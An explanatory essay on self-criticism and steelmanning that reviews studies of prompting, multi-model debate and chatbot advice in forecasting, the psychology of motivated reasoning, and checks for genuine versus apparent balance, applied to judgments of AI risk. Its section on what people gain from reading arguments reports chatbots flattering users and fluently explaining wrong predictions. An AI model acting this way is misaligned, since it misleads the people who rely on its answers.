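Nobody had published those 13 experiments, so a chatbot couldn't have found them either. But it could have found the 12 published cases and written a page of objections to them in a few minutes. Some people now use language models for this instead of arguing with themselves.

One forum user describes giving a claim to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web before writing a report. The prompt asks for the strongest arguments for and against the claim, the strongest replies to those arguments, and the strongest answers to the replies. It also tells ChatGPT to think in probabilities and look for disconfirming evidence. This is steelman solitaire with the chatbot writing all the arguments and replies. The user reports a lot of success with it, but doesn't describe any check on whether the conclusions were right.

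A language model might give a better answer after writing out both sides of a question, or the person who asked might reach a better one after reading them.

### Prompts that tell a model to doubt itself

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) had four language models answer 100 forecasting questions, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. They asked each question plainly and then with each of 37 additions to the prompt. The table shows how some of these additions changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

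| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Do a premortem | −0.008 |
| Criticise your own answer | −0.004 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful additions had statistically significant effects. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so an improvement of 0.008 from a premortem would be small even if it were real. In a simpler analysis that the team had also planned, the two additions about similar past cases helped significantly, but the premortem and the list of pros and cons did not once the team corrected for the number of tests.

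In a second study, the team tried longer prompts on six models. One prompt, written by superforecasters, was close to a search for cruxes. It told the model to name two or three statements that would change its odds if true, give new odds for each, and then settle on a final forecast. This prompt made the score worse by 0.023. But it only had the model suppose that each statement was true, and a crux is useful mainly because someone can check it.

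Those models date from 2024. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer ones by asking for five weighted estimates in a single reply. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%, and its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

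Although the five numbers resemble an inner crowd, the model produces each one with the earlier ones in its context. Averaging casino visitors' guesses helped more when the guesses were made weeks apart. Jhang found no consistent gain in accuracy from the longer format. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as several estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

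### Debates among copies of one model

Another approach is to run several copies of a model, show each copy the others' answers and let it answer again. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that this improved answers to factual and reasoning questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a paper from the same year, concluded that models working alone could not yet correct their own reasoning.

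These early results are a poor guide to current models. Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, so a prompt to think again may help less than it used to. Researchers have also begun to ask whether debate works better than collecting several answers and taking the most common one.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a small model with and without debate. In some runs, the copies debated for two to five rounds and then voted. In others, they voted on their first answers.

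| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72% | 62% |
| Five copies, best form of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

With Qwen, voting's advantage over debate came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and no form of debate scored above 84%. On the other six tests, voting and the best form of debate both scored about 73%. For five of the six combinations of model and debate format, average accuracy was lower after five rounds of debate than after two.

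Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each copy's belief is a set of *S* points divided among the possible answers, and a share *p* of them is on the right one. The copy sees *n* answers and adds a point for each. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the expected new share is

(*pS* + *pn*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

For example, a copy with 6 of its 10 points on the right answer sees five answers, of which three are right on average, so it ends up with 9 of 15 points on the right answer, which is still 60%. A single debate can move the copies toward the right answer or away from it, but debating doesn't bring them closer on average.

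Voting, by contrast, makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is true. Suppose five copies choose independently between two answers, one of which is right. If each copy has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

The explanation assumes that copies of the model count one another's answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. If arguments for true answers tend to be more convincing, debate could do better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a competing proof that debate converges on the truth when it starts from a correct answer, and proposes having one participant lead instead of treating them all alike. But *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies correcting their own answers in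 isolation did better than copies in an unguided debate.

On questions with no correct answer, models can disagree at length without changing their conclusions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 political and social questions among two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6. The models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies, depending on the group, when instructed to be friendly, but in only 10–19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet in every group, at least 92% of the models' final choices were the same as their first. Keeping an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, but a reader of the hostile transcripts could easily think the conclusions had survived a serious challenge, even though the instructions had produced much of the disagreement.

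### Different models with similar mistakes

Asking several copies of a model is like asking one person to guess again, because the copies share that model's lasting bias as well as any bias common to all models. Using models from different companies should remove some of the bias specific to one model.

Some evidence suggests that language models forecast better after reading one another's reasons if the group contains different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. They scored the forecasts using log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily and is better when lower. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 worked from the same information, their score improved from 0.501 to 0.481. The score for three copies of one model worsened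 from 0.525 to 0.545, a change that could be chance. The mixed groups' improvement would narrowly miss statistical significance after a strict correction for the study's four comparisons.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a clearer benefit. Three small models from different companies estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. The average of their first guesses was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the number they agreed on after discussion by about 2.5. Discussion also produced better estimates than only showing the models one another's numbers, so the messages seem to have been useful. Discussion did not improve the estimates of groups made up of copies of the same model.

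In a second task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and discussion brought their ratings closer to the human reviewers' decisions. This improvement is less certain, because the reviewers could have been wrong.

Mixing models has limited benefit because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked one at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

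A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each model's error has variance *V*, and any two models' errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average of *n* models then has variance

*V*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If *r* is 0.8, adding a second model reduces the variance by only 10%, and adding infinitely many reduces it by 20%, the same reduction as 1.25 independent models would give.

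Adding a less accurate model to a combined forecast can help more than adding a more accurate one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was only the third most accurate forecasting model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts were less similar to the others'. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) attributes the benefit of a crowd to weakly correlated errors rather than to a wide spread of estimates. Telling one model to be an optimist and another a pessimist will spread out their estimates, but both may still overlook the same fact.

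### What people gain from reading the arguments

Even if a model's own answer doesn't improve, its arguments might help a person who hadn't thought of them. One worry is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested the effect of this on 557 people, using a version of the 2, 4, 6 task in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. People guessed the rule, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another example that fitted the hidden rule.

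| How the chatbot gave examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Taken from a random list | 29.5% |

The chatbot with no special instructions raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be flattering. People had some reason to be more confident if they thought the examples were drawn at random from the sequences that fit the rule. Suppose ten sequences fit a person's guess and 1,000 fit the real rule. A random example that fits the guess would be 100 times as likely if the guess were correct. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would produce such an example whether or not the guess was correct, so the example is no evidence for the guess.

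When people tried to guess the rule behind number sequences, examples chosen to contradict their guesses helped less than random ones. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and sees 2, 8, 14 learns that the guess was wrong, but may move on to "increasing even numbers". A random list might include a sequence that goes down. For the same reason, asking a chatbot to attack one's view may be less useful than asking for all the evidence on the question.

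*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports much better results from a larger experiment. In it, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 types that included investing money and updating probabilities. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. But the discussions still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and only 10% of 249 surveyed researchers had expected a shift that large.

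On tasks with correct answers, the chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain, and raised their confidence by 0.14. It also raised their confidence by 0.12 on decisions that depended on their preferences, where nobody could say whether they had chosen better. People enjoyed a more flattering version of the chatbot less and found it less useful.

These two experiments are compatible. In many of the decisions, the chatbot could supply facts or a method that the person lacked, and this seems to have outweighed the flattery. In the number task, it could supply only examples, and badly chosen examples were no help.

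Forecasting experiments have also had mixed results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and those with an advanced assistant were 24–28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. An assistant designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates provided much of the same benefit. This suggests people may have gained more from having another estimate than from good arguments.

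In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more confident and less accurate, while those who talked to one another became more cautious and more accurate. But the study covered only one share price, and if it had ended up higher, the ChatGPT group's optimism would have looked like good judgment.

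Persuasive arguments can make it harder to tell when a model is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when it explained them, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. A model that can fluently explain a wrong answer can also argue fluently for either side of a debate.

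### Artificial devil's advocates

A chatbot may be better suited than a person to argue a view that nobody present holds. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people who have to play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that constant opposition strains relations with colleagues. A chatbot has no working relationships to protect and loses no work of its own if the researcher's project turns out to be a mistake. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions.

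People don't always think the effort is worthwhile. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of groups used an AI devil's advocate. One felt less isolated because someone else had disagreed too. Another thought it was better to decide without AI and "use less energy" if the outcome would be the same anyway. Neither comment is evidence of whether the groups decided well.

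Asking a model to criticise its own answer for the reader's benefit has more direct support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI's answer when it gave reasons the answer might be wrong instead of reasons it was right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also concludes that people can benefit from a debate even when some models don't.

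### The researcher's chatbot

The alignment researcher tells a chatbot that she gives her claim about graders a 30% chance of being true and asks for the best arguments on both sides. It writes 13 reasons to doubt the claim and 8 to believe it. This is roughly the imbalance that Conlon and Schwardmann found, so she shouldn't judge the claim by counting reasons. She starts a new conversation, leaves out her estimate, and asks for a single strong case for the claim.

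The case is excellent, but it is even weaker evidence than her own steelman was. She had put her chances of writing a good one at 90% if the claim was true and 80% if it was false. For the chatbot, she might say 99% and 98%. Her odds become

(3/7) × (0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.433,

which is a probability of 30.2%, compared with 33% after her own steelman.

She learns more by comparing separate answers. Reber and colleagues found that five of a model's nine forecasts of a game revealed 61% of the factual disagreements that appeared across all nine. So she asks for a forecast in five new conversations and gets 25%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 50%. The two highest forecasts assume that mistakes in graders remain throughout training, while the two lowest assume that developers find and correct them before it ends, a possibility she had never considered.

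The five average 37%, but they all come from one model and probably share its bias. A model from another company gives 38%, which is only slightly reassuring because both models may have learned from the same papers. If those papers omit something about how companies train models, every case that either model writes, for or against, will omit it too. But she now knows to ask someone who runs such training how often developers correct a grader before the run is over.

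## How to tell real self-criticism from the appearance of balance

By now the alignment researcher could write several pages of arguments for and against her claim about graders and end with "so I still think 30%". She might have settled on 30% before she started writing and kept it regardless of what she found, and a colleague reading those pages might still admire her fairness.

An author's self-criticism is real if she would have reached a different conclusion had the arguments turned out differently. If she fixed the conclusion beforehand, stating both sides gives only the appearance of balance.

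Three hypothetical researchers each give a claim a 30% probability, then spend an afternoon looking for arguments. Each has a 20% chance of finding a strong new reason to believe it, a 50% chance of finding reasons that cancel out, and a 30% chance of finding that the case for it is weaker than she thought. The table shows the probability each would then give.

| | Strong new reason | Reasons cancel out | Case is weaker | Average |
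|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of balance | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Honest argument | 45% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Retreat to 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The honest researcher also ends at 30% half the time, and she may write the same page as the researcher who had already made up her mind. An unchanged view therefore doesn't prove bad faith.

The researcher who retreats to 50% changes her number and may look the most open-minded of the three, but she also ignores the arguments. If the honest researcher's probabilities are right, her expected Brier score is 0.2025, compared with 0.21 for the researcher who never moves and 0.25 for the one who retreats to 50% (lower is better). Retreating to 50% therefore makes the estimate worse than leaving it unchanged. The appearance of balance does harm mostly by misleading people about how hard someone has tested a conclusion.

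### The sceptical case

A sceptic could argue that self-criticism on speculative questions mostly produces this appearance. The case has four premises:

1. People who reason alone mostly look for support for what they already think.
2. They accept weak arguments from themselves that they would reject from someone else.
3. On speculative questions, no result arrives to correct them.
4. Readers, and authors themselves, treat a page with both sides on it as a sign that the author weighed them.

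Most open questions in alignment lack results. There is also some evidence that people are too easily impressed by how reasoning looks. Raters preferred longer explanations of forecasts, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Students who followed the four steps of dialectical bootstrapping became more confident in their final answers, though the answers were no better. The case therefore depends mainly on the two premises about how people reason on their own.

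### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. Listeners benefit from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they check whether a message fits what they already believe. Speakers who can't rely on trust offer reasons meant to pass this check. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, we would expect people to look for arguments for their own side when they speak and to judge arguments more fairly when they listen.

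In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. People tend to choose E and 4, the cards the rule mentions, and then think of reasons to justify their choice. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but about 80% gave the right answer after working in groups. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only once someone had convinced them, so they weren't just deferring to the cleverest person.

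People seem able to look for counterexamples when they want a claim to be false. In one version of the puzzle, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. More than half of the participants who belonged to the group and found the stereotype unflattering chose the right cards, compared with less than 20% of everyone else.

Thinking alone can also make opinions more extreme. In another experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, people listened to a recording of someone very pleasant or very unpleasant. Those who then had time to think about the person gave more extreme opinions than those the experimenters distracted. When people wrote short essays about a topic, the shift in their opinions correlated with the number and direction of the arguments they wrote.

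All this supports the premise that people look for support for their own views, but mostly when nobody tells them to do otherwise. Mercier and Sperber themselves cite Koriat and colleagues' finding that people became less overconfident when they had to write reasons against their answers, so an instruction can overcome some of the bias. It doesn't do so reliably, since in the 2, 4, 6 number task, fewer than one person in ten managed to test their own guess by trying to prove it false, even when told to.

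### Rejecting one's own argument

The best evidence that people go easy on their own arguments comes from *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016). In an online study, 237 people answered five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer.

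On one problem, the experimenters falsely told each person that she had given a different answer, and presented her real answer and explanation as someone else's. The answer they attributed to her was the right one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

When the experimenters revealed the trick, 53% of people said they had noticed it. Of the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument. They had been more likely to reject their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%).

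A second experiment, with 174 people, first asked for a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. People then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds, but only 23 out of 164 did so on the problem used for the trick. Among people who later missed the trick, the share of correct answers on this problem changed as follows:

| Stage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Quick answer | 53% |
| After writing an argument for it | 43% |
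| After judging the same argument as someone else's | 64% |

Writing an argument did not help these people find their mistakes. Reading it as a stranger's did.

The result has two weaknesses. The analysis left out everyone who said they had noticed the trick, which in the first experiment excluded 64% of the people who had been right but only 41% of those who had been wrong. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the remaining participants may just not have been paying much attention.

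Besides disguising the argument's author, the trick presented a rival answer to people as their own. For anyone who had been wrong, that rival was the right answer. No group judged its own argument, correctly labelled, alongside the same rival, so some of the improvement may have come from comparing two answers. If so, the alignment researcher could get part of the benefit on her own by writing "70% or more" at the top of a page and asking whether her reasons for 30% rule it out.

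### Replies to the theory

Several critics accept much of the evidence but dispute the evolutionary explanation. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument but thinks people came to use it to reflect and to make decisions about the future. In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran suggest that reasoning has the structure of a dialogue but serves a person's own deliberation. Mercier and Sperber reply that reasoning can have these uses even if they aren't its main function, and that its resemblance to a dialogue is a sign that it evolved for argument.

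Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, asks how a bias towards one's own beliefs would benefit a speaker. The bias helps me convince other people only of what I already believe, true or false, not of whatever it would suit me for them to believe. If you and I have the same evidence about tomorrow's weather, I gain nothing by convincing you of my forecast, which is as likely as yours to be the irrational one. If I have better evidence, I could just show it to you. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, also questions whether evolution favoured the bias, and looks instead at how social and cultural settings shape the way people make and judge arguments.

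These objections don't much help someone who reasons alone. Even if evolution did not produce the bias, the researcher still has it. Evans's reply gives her a little more hope, because a capacity that people have adapted to a new use may work better with practice or the right instructions.

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) poses a more awkward problem for the claim that people judge other people's arguments well. The study measured people's beliefs about eight claims and then had them rate arguments of the kind found on social media. The ratings depended more on whether people already agreed than on how good the argument was. FORRT's record of replications lists one successful replication, though Deans-Browne led that one too. Participants could still distinguish better arguments from worse ones, rating good arguments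 above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority. But someone who asks a colleague to judge her arguments may only be replacing her own bias with his.

### Writing the conclusion first

In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" works for the owner of box B, who offered him more than the owner of box A did. He writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of box B. The signs may be real, but his conclusion depends only on who paid him. A curious person who first listed all the signs for both boxes would have written a different conclusion if the signs had been different.

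Yudkowsky gives the example of a driver who hates expensive repairs, hears his brakes squeal, and looks for reasons to believe they might be fine. The driver's safety depends on the rule that chose his conclusion, which is never to repair anything expensive, so finding better arguments won't make him safer. In another essay, Yudkowsky warns against playing devil's advocate as an exercise, because it trains people to argue well for whichever side they pick. On this view, a researcher who writes a steelman every week may be getting better at defending anything, including her own mistakes.

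However, people's first conclusions are rarely fixed. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply on the same forum, describes a more ordinary process in which people reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasons that support it, and then check those reasons. The checking is biased because they stop as soon as their side is ahead and keep going when it isn't. A commenter on the original essay suggests that the first conclusion is often only pencilled in. Someone might start at 65 when a fair assessment would give 45, and end up at 55 after working through the arguments. This person's self-criticism is real but incomplete. The appearance of balance is the extreme case, in which even strong arguments don't change the number.

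Ignoring everything a clever arguer writes would also be a mistake. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, recalls drawing this lesson from the essay and later rejecting it. A valid mathematical proof is still valid even if its author never looked for a disproof. For weaker arguments, Demski recommends estimating how convincing a one-sided case would look whether or not its conclusion were true, and changing one's mind only as far as the actual case differs from that estimate. The researcher did this when she moved from 30% to only 33% after writing a persuasive steelman.

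Yudkowsky meant the essay as a warning about one's own thinking, not as a way to dismiss opponents. But people who know they have a bias don't always want to remove it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, report that people can notice morality influencing their beliefs and approve of that influence. For example, an alignment researcher who thinks it would be irresponsible to sound reassuring might knowingly keep her risk estimate high.

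### Who will read it

Having to explain a judgment to others can make someone more self-critical or more defensive. Mercier and Sperber cite research showing that people who have already committed to an opinion tend to strengthen it when they must justify it, a tendency psychologists call bolstering.

A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask, and if people don't know the audience's views, because they could otherwise simply move towards them.

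Suppose the researcher posts her 30% estimate on a forum where most readers expect training to push models towards their graders, and then promises a follow-up on the other side's best arguments. She may defend the number because she has already stated it in public, or drift towards the view she knows her readers hold. Either way, the follow-up can include both sides. Before forming any estimate, she would do better to agree to explain her reasoning to two well-informed people whose opinions she doesn't know, though such people can be hard to find in a small field.

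### What probability theory requires

There is a mathematical limit on how an exercise should change a person's mind. Suppose it can end in several ways, exactly one of which will happen. Write *P*(*i*) for the probability that it ends in way *i*, and *P*(*C* | *i*) for the probability the researcher would then give her claim *C*. Before she begins, the average of her possible later credences is

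Σ *P*(*i*) *P*(*C* | *i*) = Σ *P*(*C* and *i*)
= *P*(*C*).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the ways *C* can be true. So a coherent reasoner's expected credence after an exercise equals her credence before it. If the researcher knows that arguing with herself always takes her from 30% to 45%, and she trusts the result, she should already be at 45%.

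Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives this proof for two outcomes and illustrates it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. They considered both possibilities, but if fear is evidence of guilt, calm has to be evidence of innocence.

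As Demski explains, this rule requires only that the average change be zero, and the direction can still be quite predictable. The researcher might have an 80% chance of dropping from 30% to 25% and a 20% chance of rising to 50%. She can expect to go down, but her average is still 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50%, or 30%. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is therefore wrong, taken literally, to advise anyone who can anticipate moving in a particular direction to make the move now.

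A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the researcher has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, which no real person has. Someone who thinks 391 has a 60% chance of being prime may notice that it is 17 × 23 and lower her estimate to zero. She has learned no new facts about the world, but until she did the arithmetic she couldn't have known to change her estimate. In the same way, the researcher may not yet have thought of the argument that will change her mind, so she can't allow for it in advance. A large change after an hour's thought is therefore not a sign of irrationality, and for someone new to a subject it may be the purpose of the exercise.

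The rule becomes useful again once she has a record. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* quotes Yudkowsky describing how he learned more about a subject and then realised that almost any specific fact would have pushed his opinion the same way. Someone who has had this experience several times can start to expect it.

But if her estimates keep changing in the same direction, there are two possible explanations. Her starting estimates may be too low, in which case she should raise them, or the exercise may push people upwards regardless of the truth, in which case she should trust it less. In her invented case, the four steps raised her estimate from 30% to 45%, listing contrary reasons raised it to 40%, and the steelman raised it to 33%. This is partly because someone who starts at 30% and argues against herself looks only for reasons to go up. She can't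 tell from the changes alone which explanation is right, and would need claims whose answers she eventually learns.

### Checks an author can use

The researcher is less likely to fool herself if she writes down her credence before she starts arguing with herself. Otherwise she may finish at 40% and wrongly remember starting there, or claim to have moved a long way when she hardly moved. Writing the number down takes little effort, but she can easily cheat by writing 20% so that she can later "change her mind" to the 30% she wanted. Publishing the number could also encourage her to defend it, so a dated private note is better.

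A researcher can look at how her estimates changed over many exercises. If half of honest exercises leave a view unchanged, as in the table of three researchers, the chance that five in a row will do so is about 3% (0.5⁵). If she has never changed her mind in a dozen attempts, she has reason to question whether the exercises could have changed it.

She should also check whether her changes drift in one direction, by averaging them separately for claims that started below 50% and claims that started above it. A single average can hide a drift. If she moves one claim from 30% to 40% and another from 70% to 60%, her average change is zero, even though she moved towards 50% both times. For a coherent reasoner, both separate averages should be close to zero.

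If her changes typically vary by about 10 points, she needs about 16 exercises on each side of 50% before an average drift of 5 points stands out from chance (the standard error is then 10/√16 = 2.5 points, half the drift). The record can also mislead her. Estimates that jump up and down at random would pass both tests, although she would only be adding noise. And if many of the claims are closely related, one good argument could rightly move them all in the same direction.

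Another check is to show opponents her statement of their view and ask if they accept it. The colleague who thinks the claim is 95% likely rejected her strongest version of his argument, and she learned that his real reason was different from the one she had given. But an opponent may accept a bad summary out of politeness or reject a good one because it makes his view look weak, and one opponent can't speak for all of them. Even if everyone accepts her summary, she has shown only that she understands the view, not that she has considered adopting it.

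She can also ask whether she did anything differently afterwards. After the premortem she added an early comparison of model versions to her programme, which is harder to fake than a paragraph about risks. The excuses on her list, such as the speed of the field, led to no change. But an honest exercise often shouldn't change a decision. In the table of three researchers, the honest one never gets above 45%, so with a threshold of 50% she would choose the same project every time. The one who retreats to 50% would choose the project on graders every time, for no good reason. The check works better if she writes down beforehand what would change her plans, as she did with her crux.

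### Checks a reader can use

A reader has less evidence than the author about whether the self-criticism is real. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked how anyone could tell whether an author had written the conclusion first. Another suggested looking at the author's past accuracy, her incentives, and whether she left out evidence on one side.

Past accuracy is the most informative of these when it exists, but a researcher on speculative questions may have no record. Incentives are easier to find, but nearly everyone has some, and a person with a strong motive can still be right. A reader can check for missing evidence by picking several relevant studies without consulting the author's list, then counting how many the author mentions. If she cites four of the five that support her and none of the five that don't, her argument is less balanced than it looks. But if the whole field shares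 her bias, the reader's selection may have the same gap.

A reader can also ask the author for her dated notes, which would show her estimate from before she argued with herself and perhaps what would have changed it. The notes don't guarantee that the self-criticism was real, since she could have done the exercise several times and kept the notes that made her look best.

### Leaving the weighing to the field

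Perhaps individual researchers don't need to be balanced. Mercier and Sperber argue that people who disagree but share an interest in the truth can divide the work, with each looking for arguments on one side and everyone judging the results. Dogramaci quotes their example of two engineers who want to build a good bridge. Ella prefers a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. They could each research the pros and cons of both designs and average their ratings. Or Ella could look for the advantages of the suspension bridge and the faults of the cantilever while Dick did the reverse, which would halve the number of arguments each had to find.

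In a related argument from 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising theory. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods, exactly one of which can work, and everyone gives the first a 60% chance of being right. Ten people working on the right method have a 90% chance of success, and five have an 80% chance. If all ten choose the first method, the field's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If they split evenly, five are on the right method either way, so the chance is 80%. Researchers who each pick the likelier method would all choose the first, so the field benefits if some are stubborn or want credit for an unfashionable discovery.

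The philosophers Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright go further and argue that scientists need not believe the conclusions they publish. A paper can be useful to a debate even if its author privately thinks it is probably wrong.

Dogramaci doubts that dividing the search for arguments explains why the bias evolved, because the reasons that matter in everyday life usually aren't hard to find. But he accepts that designing a bridge is unusually difficult, and that two mathematicians might discover more if one spent their life trying to prove a conjecture and the other trying to refute it than if each had divided their time. Alignment research seems closer to these cases than to everyday life, so his objection does little to weaken the argument as it applies to researchers.

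Somebody has to argue the other side, and in a field whose members learned from the same few papers, perhaps nobody will. Mercier and Sperber report that when people who already agree discuss a question, their views tend to become more extreme, because everyone adds reasons and nobody challenges them. Readers also have to judge the arguments well, and they may not if they give more weight to their prior beliefs than to an argument's quality.

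The success of groups on the card puzzle may not carry over either. One person who sees the answer can show the others why it is right, but nobody can do that for a claim about what training does to models until someone runs the experiment. Mercier and Sperber accept that the best available arguments sometimes support the wrong conclusion, and mention the geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's proposal that the continents move.

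Kitcher's argument also supports less one-sidedness than it may seem to. A researcher can choose the less promising method because too few others are working on it, while still giving it a 40% chance of working. The field benefits when people work on different methods, and they can often do that without being biased about which will work. Some people may need to believe in a project to stay motivated for years, which gives others a reason to discount their estimates.

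Still, one-sided argument among colleagues who really disagree may be better than a balanced page written alone. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in a reply to critics, write that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. The alignment researcher could write the best case against her claim, let the colleague who gave the 95% estimate write the best case for it, and ask a third person to read both without knowing who wrote which. She would still need her own estimate, because the field may take years to weigh the arguments and she has to choose a project now.

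## Whether structured argument has improved judgments of AI risk

Researchers have twice brought together people who disagree about the danger from AI and had them argue about it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and a smaller project followed in April and May 2023. In both, participants argued with people who believed what they were saying, as Mill recommended, but hardly anyone's estimate of the risk changed much.

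Part of the explanation may be the questions, which differ from those in the psychologists' experiments in ways that weaken the techniques.

### How questions about AI risk differ from the experiments

Forecasters who give too much weight to their own objections can discover the mistake once an election is decided, but they may never discover it when they estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. This problem is most serious for premortems and lists of contrary reasons, which can lower confidence too far.

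People also disagree about what the words mean. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a survey of the tournament's participants in which superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. The survey defined its arrival as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Yet the same group gave a median chance of 3% that such growth would happen by 2100, thirty years later. Disputed terms are most harmful to steelmanning and the search for cruxes. Two people may agree that their disagreement depends on whether transformative AI arrives by 2070 without noticing that they mean different things by it.

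When one of two estimates is a very small probability, the result depends heavily on how they are averaged. Suppose someone first puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and then, after arguing with herself, at 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 1.6%. Dialectical bootstrapping uses the ordinary average, but it was designed for quantities such as dates, and nobody has shown which average is better for probabilities like these.

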